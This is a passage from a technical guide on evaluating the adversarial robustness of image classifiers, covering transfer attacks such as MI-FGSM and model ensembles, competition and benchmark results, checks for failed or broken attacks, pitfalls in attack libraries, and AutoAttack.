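Transfer also depends heavily on the maximum perturbation, ε. When Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40 grey levels, both iterative attacks soon reached 100% success on the source model, while transfer to ResNet-152 kept rising roughly in proportion to ε. A transfer rate measured at 16/255 is therefore weak evidence about a defence claimed to be robust at 8/255.

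### Attacking several models at once

An image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another one. To attack K models together, Dong and colleagues average their logits:

Z(x) = w₁Z₁(x) + … + w_K·Z_K(x)

The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The attack computes the cross-entropy from the averaged logits and then runs MI-FGSM as usual. It can also average the models' probabilities or losses instead.

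A two-class example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 logits on model A and trails by 2 on model B, so the image already fools B. Each table entry is how fast the combined loss rises as the correct class's lead on the corresponding model falls.

| What the attack averages | Pressure on A | Pressure on B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Probabilities | 0.002 | 0.094 |
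| Losses | 0.001 | 0.440 |

Averaging the losses or probabilities puts nearly all the attack's effort into model B, which is already wrong. Averaging the logits pushes equally on both models. But a model whose logits are 100 times as large as the others', such as a distilled network, will dominate the average unless the evaluator rescales the logits first.

In the 2017 tests, Dong and colleagues held out one of the four ordinary networks and attacked the other three together. The table shows success rates on the held-out network.

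| Held-out model | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Using several source models helps about as much as momentum. Against Inception v3, I-FGSM with three sources reached 72.1%, slightly more than MI-FGSM with the best single source (69.8%). MI-FGSM with three sources reached 87.9%.

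The adversarially trained networks were harder to fool, but still not robust. One test held out the version of Inception v3 trained with four models and used the other six networks as sources. In 20 steps, I-FGSM fooled the held-out network on 18.7% of images, and MI-FGSM fooled it on 40.3%. The sources included two other adversarially trained networks, one of them closely related to the target, so the attacker in this test knew a good deal about the defence.

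Targeted examples transfer far less often than untargeted ones, because the second model has to make the same mistake as the first. Even with a perturbation budget of 48/255 and six source models, MI-FGSM made held-out ordinary networks predict the chosen class on only 11% to 18% of images, and adversarially trained ones on less than 1%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own attack or defence have little incentive to build a strong opponent for it. Google Brain organised the 2017 competition to supply strong opponents. Teams entered attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, scoring attacks by the number of errors they caused and defences by the number of images they classified correctly. In their report on the competition, Kurakin and colleagues call this a better simulation of real security than a defender's own tests, though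 less conclusive than a proof.

The organisers collected new images so that nobody could tune an entry to a familiar test set. They labelled the images with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept 5,000 secret for final scoring. The attack budget varied between 4/255 and 16/255.

Dong and colleagues won the untargeted contest by running MI-FGSM on the averaged logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. When Xie and colleagues rebuilt that entry and ran it against six of the competition's models, its average success rate was 66.4%. But three of the six were baseline models that the attack had also used as sources, and it fooled those at least 95% of the time. The other three, the top three defences, give a fairer measure of transfer, and against them the attack succeeded on 14.9%,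 45.7% and 46.6% of images, an average of 36%.

Several members of Dong's team also worked on the defence with the 14.9% figure. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), it won its own contest, which included 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, beating 106 other teams' entries. It passes each image through a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations, then averages the logits of four classifiers. Its developers trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several models at once, like the winning attack.

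Within months, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reported that this kind of denoiser is not robust to an attacker with full access. A defence can therefore rank first against more than 150 transfer attacks and still have adversarial examples that an attacker can find using its gradients.

The organisers required teams to publish their code, and a follow-up contest in 2018 used nearly identical rules. Alzantot (2018), whose team won both attack tracks, writes in *CAAD 2018* that entrants could build directly on the 2017 entries.

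### Where MI-FGSM stands in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. For most of the untargeted tests, they computed examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. They again used a budget of 16/255, with ten steps. Transformers divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, so their internal structure differs greatly from ResNet-50's.

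The table shows success rates for six of the attacks. The last column leaves out ResNet-50, because success on the source model isn't transfer.

| Attack | Vision transformer (ViT) | 2017 denoiser | Average, 13 models | Average without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.9% | 8.8% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 5.9% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 17.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 31.9% | 47.5% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
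| MEF, the best gradient-based attack | 68.4% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS, the best input-transformation attack | 90.6% | 98.1% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

MI-FGSM still transfers better than I-FGSM, but newer attacks transfer far better than both. An evaluator who used only MI-FGSM would find that the transformer resists 85% of the transferred images and might call it robust. With the same source model and budget, OPS fools the transformer on nine out of ten images. OPS also defeats the denoiser that won in 2017.

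MEF is one of the attacks that look for flat regions of high loss. Input-transformation attacks instead change the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact view of it. In the early version by Xie and colleagues, each step has a 50% chance of resizing the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padding it to 330. Adding this to MI-FGSM raised the share of adversarial examples made on Inception v3 that fooled Inception v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%. OPS combines a range of transformations with random perturbations.

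Many of these newer attacks still use MI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues make it the default base for attacks that transform the input, change the loss, modify the source model or combine several models. Results for OPS and similar methods therefore usually show what the method adds to momentum. In 2025, Tao and colleagues built AdaMI on MI-FGSM and listed eight other momentum-based attacks that aim to improve transfer.

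Averaging over several source models still helps. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack, which used four convolutional networks as sources, had an average success rate of 52% on the nine remaining models, compared with 28% for MI-FGSM using ResNet-50 alone.

### Unfair comparisons

Several attacks published after VMI-FGSM (2021) scored below it in the benchmark. AdaMSI-FGM, the 2024 attack with a convergence proof, averaged 39.9%, only 1.6 percentage points above MI-FGSM. AI-FGTM, which is based on Adam, averaged 36.3%, below MI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues take such results as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. They also found that some developers of input-transformation attacks had compared their attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are generally weaker.

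Comparisons on the benchmark can also be unfair because some attacks use much more computation than others. VMI-FGSM computes 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, and many of the strongest attacks likewise average gradients over several altered copies of the image. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use. The extra computation is usually worthwhile for an evaluator trying to break a defence. But if the aim is to show that one attack idea is better than another, both attacks should compute the same number of gradients.

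### Errors the attack did not cause

The benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the target model mislabels the attacked image, even if the model would also have misclassified the original. This inflates the success rates of attacks on models with low accuracy on unmodified images, and adversarial training tends to lower that accuracy.

I-FGSM scored 39.7% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model and 5.9% on the 2017 denoiser, while MI-FGSM scored 40.6% and 17.9%. The adversarially trained model looks like the easier target for both attacks, but it may make more mistakes even without an attack.

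Suppose the model misclassifies 38% of the original images, and the attacks don't accidentally correct any of them. I-FGSM would then have caused errors on only 2.7% of the images the model had classified correctly, and MI-FGSM on 4.2%. OPS, which scored 60.9%, would have caused errors on 37%. The ranking stays the same, but I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which seemed fairly effective, would have had almost no effect. The targeted tests fit this reading, since most of the attacks produced the chosen class on this model less than 1% of the time, while OPS did so 45.2% of the time.

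Dong and colleagues (2017) tested only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this one of their rules for transfer tests in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They also object to the usual budget of 16/255, because a change that large can spoil an image for many models even if the models share no particular weakness. They recommend 4/255 for untargeted tests and 16/255 for targeted tests. Targeted tests at 4/255 are too strict to be useful, since most attacks almost never succeed.

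Researchers divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target model. If transferred examples fool a model on 30% of images and a direct attack fools it on 40%, the ratio is 0.75. This avoids mistaking a model's general robustness for resistance to transfer. A ratio above 1 means the transferred examples worked better than the direct attack, which is a warning sign of misleading gradients.

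### Choosing the source model

An undefended copy of the target is a good source of adversarial examples for exposing a defence that only hides its gradients, but it can be a poor source for attacking one that has changed the model itself. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that examples may transfer weakly between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one of the same design, but can transfer better between robust networks of different designs.

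*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates how much an attacker gains from being able to choose a defended source model. It compares two games between an attacker and a defender. In the first, the attacker must use an undefended source model, and in the second, the attacker may choose a defended one. Having this choice increased the expected loss of accuracy by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. The increases were 12.58 and 4.22 percentage points, so the ratios are large partly because the loss was small in the first game.

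The effect can be much larger for defences that clean the image before classifying it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran PGD through one such defence, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, and tested the resulting examples on other defences based on filters, compression and diffusion. At a budget of only 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the defences used the same classifier after the cleaning step, so the attacker knew more than in an ordinary transfer attack. An evaluator with full access also knows the classifier, and can run the same test by replacing a cleaning step that is hard to differentiate with a similar one that is easy to differentiate.

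## Checking that the attack worked before trusting the score

A failed attack doesn't by itself show that a model is robust, so the evaluator needs evidence that the attack was working. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of tests for this in 2019. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several of these tests into numbers that a program can compute. They point out that the developers of 13 defences published after the checklist still overestimated how robust those defences were.

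### An unlimited budget must give 100% success

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed on every image, because it can turn the image into one from another class. If it fails on some images, the attack or the gradients it uses are faulty. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no distance limit, so its ordinary success rate serves as this test. To run the test with MI-FGSM, the evaluator sets ε to 1 on the 0–1 pixel scale and increases the step size to match.

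Some scores are impossible even when the attack has a limited budget. An L∞ change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can keep more than 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a reported median adversarial distance above 9 must be wrong.

Pintor and colleagues report that PGD left a defensively distilled MNIST model with 95% accuracy. They give the perturbation budget as 0.5 in the main text and 0.3 in the appendix. If it was 0.5, that accuracy alone is enough to show that the attack failed.

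Pintor and colleagues also tried unlimited attacks on ten images for each of six published models, using two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The attacks failed on two to five images for five of the models, and on all ten for the other. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which goes further than the test supports, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search well within 8/255. The failures are a good reason to try another loss, but they don't show that the published accuracies are too high.

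### Accuracy must not rise with the budget

A perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so if measured accuracy rises as the budget grows, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget.

A curve that levels off above zero is also suspicious, because the step size may have stayed the same while ε grew. Ten steps of 2/255 can't change any value by more than 20/255, so raising ε beyond that has no effect. The evaluator should increase the step size along with ε and extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero. Counting every image broken at a small budget as broken at larger ones makes the curve consistent but doesn't strengthen the attack.

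### More steps must not weaken the attack

If doubling the number of iterations produces more errors, the original run was too short. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues write that attacks with full access to the model generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they cite one case that needed a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

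If the step size is fixed and nothing is random, the first 100 steps of a 200-step run are identical to a 100-step run, so an attack that keeps its best image can't do worse with more steps. If a longer run without randomness causes fewer errors, the attack either returns its last image or uses a step size that depends on the number of steps, T, as in MI-FGSM's usual α = ε/T. An evaluator who doubles T should keep α fixed.

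Pintor and colleagues measure convergence from the lowest loss the attack has reached so far, using a loss that the attack tries to reduce:

D = (fall in the lowest loss over the last 10 steps) / (fall over the whole run)

They treat a run as unfinished if D is 1% or more. For example, suppose the correct class's lead falls from 5.0 logits to 1.2 by step 90 and to 1.0 by step 100. The last 10 steps account for 0.2 of the 4.0-logit drop, so D is 5% and the attack needs more steps.

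The last ten steps of a ten-step run are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the loss improves at all. MI-FGSM with its published ten steps therefore can't pass this test, and the evaluator has to run it for longer or look at fewer final steps.

### Many steps must beat one

An iterative attack should find more errors than FGSM at the same budget. If FGSM does better, Carlini and colleagues suspect a mistake in the iterative attack. Gradient masking can also cause this, because the gradient very close to the image may point in a useless direction, and a single large step jumps past that region.

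Comparing an iterative attack with FGSM is a valid check only on the model whose gradients the attacks use. In Dong and colleagues' transfer tests, FGSM often beat I-FGSM on other models, even though both attacks were working correctly. The evaluator should also compare the attacks image by image, since the iterative attack can do better on average and still fail on images where FGSM succeeds.

### The loss must move

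The evaluator should plot the loss after every step for a few images. The loss should improve on most steps. If it swings up and down, a smaller step size may help. If it doesn't move at all, the gradient is probably zero.

A loss that never changes can pass a convergence test. For the distilled network, whose softmax makes the gradient vanish, Pintor and colleagues report a D of zero, the same value a perfectly converged attack gets. The evaluator therefore has to confirm that the loss changed during the attack before checking whether it converged.

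Pintor and colleagues run two checks on ten images before the attack begins. The first computes the gradient and reports a failure if it is zero or the software returns an error. The second looks for noisy gradients by comparing the loss L₀ at the image with the losses Lᵢ at 100 random points very close to it:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1

They treat a V of 10% or more as a warning. V was 2% for an ordinary model and 0.06% for an adversarially trained one. It reached 41% for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, and 100% for a defence that transforms the image at random. V is zero for the distilled network because its loss is constant, so the evaluator needs both checks.

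### Separating gradient masking from a broken attack

When an attack fails, the evaluator can check whether the code or the defence is responsible by running the same attack on an undefended model of the same design. If the attack fails there too, its code or settings are wrong. For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing one random draw and attacking that version. If the attack can't break the fixed version, it needs more work before the evaluator uses it on the randomised one.

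If the attack works on the undefended model but not on the defended one, the evaluator should try methods that don't use the defended model's gradients, such as transfer attacks or random search. Carlini and colleagues suggest running random search on about 100 images with a few hundred thousand samples each. The search begins far from the original image, and each time it finds a misclassified image, it then accepts only misclassified images closer to the original. Other methods estimate gradients from output scores or use only predicted labels. Label-only attacks need many more queries, but a defence has fewer ways to block them by accident.

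Gradient-free attacks should almost never succeed on images where the gradient-based attack failed, so if they succeed on many of them, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. If the gradient-free attacks fail too, the model may be robust, but randomness in the defence can also make them fail.

Depending on the cause, the evaluator can then fix the attack with a logit-based loss, a smooth approximation or averaging, as attacks on earlier defences did. Averaging may need many samples. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 nearby points for each average when they attacked the k-winners-take-all defence.

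### The attack must return its best image

An attack can find an adversarial example at step 40, move away from it and return a correctly classified image at step 100. Pintor and colleagues call this a silent success. They found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries returned the last image: CleverHans 4.0.0, Foolbox 3.3.3, Torchattacks 3.2.6 and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0.

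On k-winners-take-all, PGD appeared to leave the model with 67% accuracy, but 23% of the images were silent successes. Keeping the best image found during each attack would have reduced the accuracy to about 44% without extra computation. The same fault affected 12% of the programs in a test on a Windows malware detector.

For a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator can avoid the problem by adding a few lines around the attack loop:

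```
best_image = x;  best_gap = infinity

after every step:
    gap = Z(x_adv)[y] - max(Z(x_adv)[i] for i != y)
    if gap < best_gap:
        best_image = x_adv
        best_gap   = gap
```

A negative gap means that the model misclassifies the image. A minimum-norm attack should instead keep the closest image that the model misclassifies.

### Seven repaired evaluations

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences, found what had gone wrong and fixed the attacks. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per model.

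| Defence | Main faults in the attack | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | noisy gradients, last image returned, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | noisy gradients, last image returned, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diverse predictions | only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on how labels change near the image | gradients too small, too few steps | 77% | 1% |
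| JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the output | attack ignored parts of the defence | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, which adds a "reject" class | gradients too small, attack stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

The text gives the repaired JPEG result as 0.01%, but one image out of 100 is 1%, so the 0.01 in the results must be a fraction.

The attack on the ensemble only had to run longer, for 100 steps instead of ten, but the JPEG defence needed a different attack. The defence's developers had computed DeepFool examples on the model without compression and then tried them on the full defence. DeepFool's examples transfer poorly, like Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0. The repaired attack approximated the compression and the distorting layer, and pushed examples further past the decision boundary.

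Switching to APGD was less reliable than finding the fault. With cross-entropy, APGD left the distilled network at 99% accuracy, while a version that uses differences between logits reduced it to 0%. On the detector, cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 3%, but the logit-based version reduced it only to 68%.

None of the indicators raised a warning for the ordinary model, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or the adversarially trained one, which had 48%. They therefore don't flag every model that resists an attack. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defences because other researchers had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, and they set the thresholds for D and V using the same models, so the results don't show how often the indicators would catch a new kind of failure. The best evidence that they can catch one comes from deep neural rejection, a defence that some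 of the same researchers had built and that nobody had broken before.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

Evaluators rarely write attacks from scratch, so their results also depend on the library they use. *AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six libraries and the original developers' code. It runs them all as untargeted attacks, against five models on the full CIFAR-10 test set and four models on 5,000 ImageNet images.

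The benchmark limits attacks to 2,000 queries per image, or 1,000 steps of one forward and one backward pass each. It enforces this limit with a wrapper around the model that counts the passes. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example, even if the attack later discards it. Once the queries run out, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, which stops progress without crashing the attack.

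For every image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found and treats it as the best known result. Write dᵢ* for this distance, dᵢ for the distance found by the attack being scored, and ε₀ for the largest dᵢ*. The optimality score can then be written as

optimality = Σᵢ max(ε₀ − dᵢ, 0) / Σᵢ (ε₀ − dᵢ*)

where the sums cover the images that the model originally classified correctly. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

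Suppose the best known distances for four images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an attack finds 0.1, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4. Its optimality is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If both distances for the last image were 4.0, ε₀ would rise to 4.0 and the same attack would score 99%. One very robust image can make all the attacks look nearly optimal, so scores a point or two apart may hide real differences in distance. The score also compares attacks only with each other, and all of them could miss the true minimum.

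### The rankings

On CIFAR-10, DDN ranked first for L2 with an average optimality of 92.9%, just ahead of APGD. A version of APGD that tries several target classes ranked first for L∞ with 97.6%. The same two attacks also ranked first on ImageNet for L2 and L∞, respectively. The Carlini-Wagner attack wasn't in the top five for any distance, and its L∞ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10.

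These rankings apply only to short runs. The researchers shortened the Carlini-Wagner search to fit within 2,000 passes, while Carlini's released code can use 90 times as many. So the benchmark shows that DDN makes better use of limited computation, but not that it finds smaller distances than a full Carlini-Wagner run.

MI-FGSM isn't among the listed attacks. The most similar listed attack is I-FGSM, under the name BIM, and Foolbox's version of it came third for L∞ on CIFAR-10 with 94.6%. Almost all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient, and those at the very top also change their step size during the run. Only some of them use momentum.

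### One attack in five libraries

The table compares five libraries' versions of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on two CIFAR-10 models, one undefended and one trained with adversarial training and extra training data. Pass counts are the average number of forward and backward passes per image on the undefended model.

| Library | Optimality, undefended | Passes, forward / backward | Success, strongly trained | Optimality, strongly trained |
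|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 999 / 999 | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 780 / 780 | 100% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| ART | 84.8% | 475 / 1,524 | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 201 / 201 | 72.9% | 84.4% |

On the undefended model, all five implementations succeeded on at least 99.5% of images, so the success rate alone would not show how they differ. Torchattacks found errors as often as AdvLib, but at larger distances. On the strongly trained model, ART and Torchattacks failed the unlimited-budget test, and an evaluator using ART might conclude that 39% of the images have no adversarial example at any distance.

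Only Foolbox's version of the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images for all five CIFAR-10 models. AdvLib's success rate fell to 88.1% on a model trained for certified robustness, and CleverHans's fell to 59.8% on k-winners-take-all. A library's attack that works on one model may therefore not work as well on another.

ART's problem is that it runs too many backward passes. *AttackBench* explains that some code computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin loss separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. ART's counts suggest even more, about 3.2 for each forward pass. It used up its queries after fewer than half as many forward passes as AdvLib. A longer run might close much of the gap.

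In Torchattacks, the cause is visible in the source code, which keeps c fixed at 1 and doesn't search over it. In the earlier two-input example, c only has to be at least 0.08, so 1 is enough. But if the model's logits were 100 times smaller, c would have to be at least 8. With c at 1, the attack would stop at a distance of 0.025, short of the boundary, which would still be at 0.20. Adversarially trained models often need a larger c, which may explain the 72.9%.

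Torchattacks can also end a run before every image's attack has succeeded. At regular intervals (every 100 steps in a 1,000-step run), it adds up the objective for the whole batch and stops if the total has risen. The average of 201 passes matches a run that stops at the third check.

Torchattacks also leaves out the step in Carlini's code that slightly shrinks the pixel range, so pixels that are exactly black or white can never change. On MNIST, the attack can alter a digit's strokes but can't add anything to the background.

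### When success and optimality disagree

AdvLib's L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of images on one adversarially trained model but had an optimality of only 0.6%. The adversarial examples it found were nearly always farther than ε₀ from the original images. An evaluator who reported those distances would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. The same code had an optimality of 94.9% on the strongly trained model in the table, so testing it only on that model wouldn't have revealed the problem.

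Some of the published optimality scores seem inconsistent with the definition. On the strongly trained model, Torchattacks' L2 version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. The 7.6% of images it succeeded on were presumably already misclassified. An attack that changes nothing should have an optimality of 0%, but the listed score is 70.9%. The optimality scores of other implementations with low success rates are therefore doubtful too, including ART's 68.8% in the table, but the low success rates are enough to rule these implementations out. The comparison on the undefended model doesn't have this problem, because hardly any attacks failed.

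Other differences come from settings. ART's APGD uses five random starts, while the original code uses one. On CIFAR-10 under L1, ART's version had an average optimality of about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original, because the extra starts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. The researchers also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, which is easier to notice than a wrong distance.

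### Default settings for Carlini-Wagner

The default amount of computation differs greatly between libraries. The table lists each library's default settings for the L2 attack.

| Code | Search steps for c | Iterations per step | Learning rate | Initial c | Most iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's released code | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| AdverTorch | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
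| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| MindSpore | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Torchattacks | none | 50 | 0.01 | 1, fixed | 50 |

AdverTorch keeps the original settings. ARES uses a learning rate 20 times as high to make up for its short runs. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark rescales the squared distance when pixel values don't run from 0 to 1, so a value of c that works there may not work in Carlini's code.

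MindSpore rarely runs its full 5,000 iterations, because by default it stops as soon as every image in the batch has an adversarial example. The distances it returns may therefore be much larger than necessary. Setting `fast=False` makes it continue, but after the first success on an image, the code counts every later value of c as successful, even if the attack fails with that value. The search can then only lower c, and may spend its remaining steps on values that are too small.

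MindSpore's usage example also attacks a network that ends in a softmax, although the loss function expects logits. Someone who copies the example would minimise f2, the much weaker loss based on probabilities.

MindSpore and Torchattacks both return the original image when the attack fails. A failed attack therefore has a distance of 0, and averaging all the distances without checking the labels would make the model look less robust than it is.

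Defaults also change between versions. Foolbox 3.0.2 ran DDN for 10 steps by default, and the current version runs it for 100. A report should therefore give the version number as well as every setting.

### Traps in MI-FGSM

Two current implementations of MI-FGSM have different defaults.

| Setting | Torchattacks | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Step size α | 2/255 | 1/255 |
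| Steps | 10 | 20 |
| Decay factor μ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Longest possible movement | 20/255 | 20/255 |
| Protection against a zero gradient | none | adds 10⁻¹⁶ to the divisor |
| Image returned | last | last |

Robust accuracies measured with the two libraries' defaults aren't comparable, because the budgets differ by a factor of two. Both libraries default to larger steps than the original α = ε/T.

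Neither library adjusts the step size when the evaluator changes ε. According to its documentation, Torchattacks takes ε and α as separate settings. If an evaluator sets ε to 32/255 and leaves the other settings at their defaults, the attack can change each value by at most 20/255. If ε is 1/255, each step of 2/255 is twice ε, so the attack can only move values from one edge of the permitted range to the other. Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε avoids both problems.

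Torchattacks divides the gradient by its mean absolute value without checking for zero, so a zero gradient makes the accumulated gradient invalid. Depending on how the software takes the sign of an invalid value, the image either stops changing or fills with invalid values. The evaluator may count an image that stopped changing as robust. If the image is full of invalid values, the model's label is meaningless but may look like a successful attack. The evaluator should check both the gradients and the returned images for invalid values.

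ARES avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the divisor, but the constant also shrinks gradients that are tiny but not zero. If the gradient's L1 norm is 10⁻²⁰, dividing by roughly 10⁻¹⁶ leaves a norm of 0.0001 instead of 1. That gradient then contributes almost nothing to the running sum once a larger one is added. ARES accepts other loss functions, so an evaluator can replace cross-entropy with a loss based on the logits if the gradients vanish.

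Pixel scaling can make a failed attack look successful. Both libraries expect values between 0 and 1 and clip the result to that range. If the image and the model both use a 0–255 scale, clipping turns a pixel value of 120 into 1, which is almost black on that scale. The model will probably misclassify the clipped image, and the attack will seem to have succeeded at ε = 8/255 even though the pixel changed by 119 grey levels.

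If the evaluator standardises images before the attack by subtracting a mean and dividing by 0.225, a change of 8/255 to the standardised values is only 1.8 grey levels in the original image. Clipping to [0, 1] also sets all the negative values to zero. The safest arrangement is to put the standardisation inside the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixels.

Libraries also define ε differently. The basic iterative attack in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* takes ε as a proportion of the data range. A budget of eight grey levels must therefore be entered as 8/255, even for images on the 0–255 scale. Entering 8 would allow a change eight times the whole range. The default is 0.3, nearly ten times the common CIFAR-10 budget. With any library, the evaluator can catch these mistakes by comparing the intended ε with the largest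 change between the original and returned images.

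## Adding stronger attacks and reporting the result

Even a correctly implemented Carlini-Wagner or momentum iterative attack can miss adversarial examples, so evaluators now add stronger attacks. The usual minimum is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still called it the standard tool. AutoAttack reuses parts of both older attacks, with a rescaled margin loss as one of its losses and a momentum term in its version of PGD.

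### The four attacks in AutoAttack

| Attack | Method | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | the same search with a rescaled margin loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary with each of nine wrong classes as locally flat | 9 × 100 steps |
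| Square Attack | random search using only the model's output scores | 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The settings are the same for every model, so the evaluator has nothing to tune.

AutoAttack combines four attacks because most of them fail badly on some models. For each model, Croce and Hein compared the robust accuracy measured with each attack to the lowest measured with any of the four. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for APGD-DLR.

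### The automatic step size and momentum

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one step. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size unchanged, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

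After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best image it has found. With ε = 8/255, its steps begin at 16 grey levels and can shrink to 1/16 of a grey level. The smaller steps reduce the oscillation that fixed-size sign steps cause near a maximum.

Each update first takes an ordinary PGD step to a point z, then mixes in the previous movement:

z = Π(xₜ + αₜ·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75·(z − xₜ) + 0.25·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

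Only a quarter of each movement carries over to the next, so an old gradient soon has little effect, whereas MI-FGSM with μ = 1 keeps every past gradient at full weight.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. The table shows average robust accuracy for APGD and for the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and steps of ε/4. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

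| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to Carlini and Wagner's margin loss lowered the average by about 4.5 points, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. An evaluator who can make only one improvement to a PGD test should therefore change the loss.

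### The DLR loss

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the margin from 2 to 200 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. If the logits move to 3.9, 4.1 and 1, the DLR becomes 0.2/3.1, or about 0.06, and a positive value means the model misclassifies the input.

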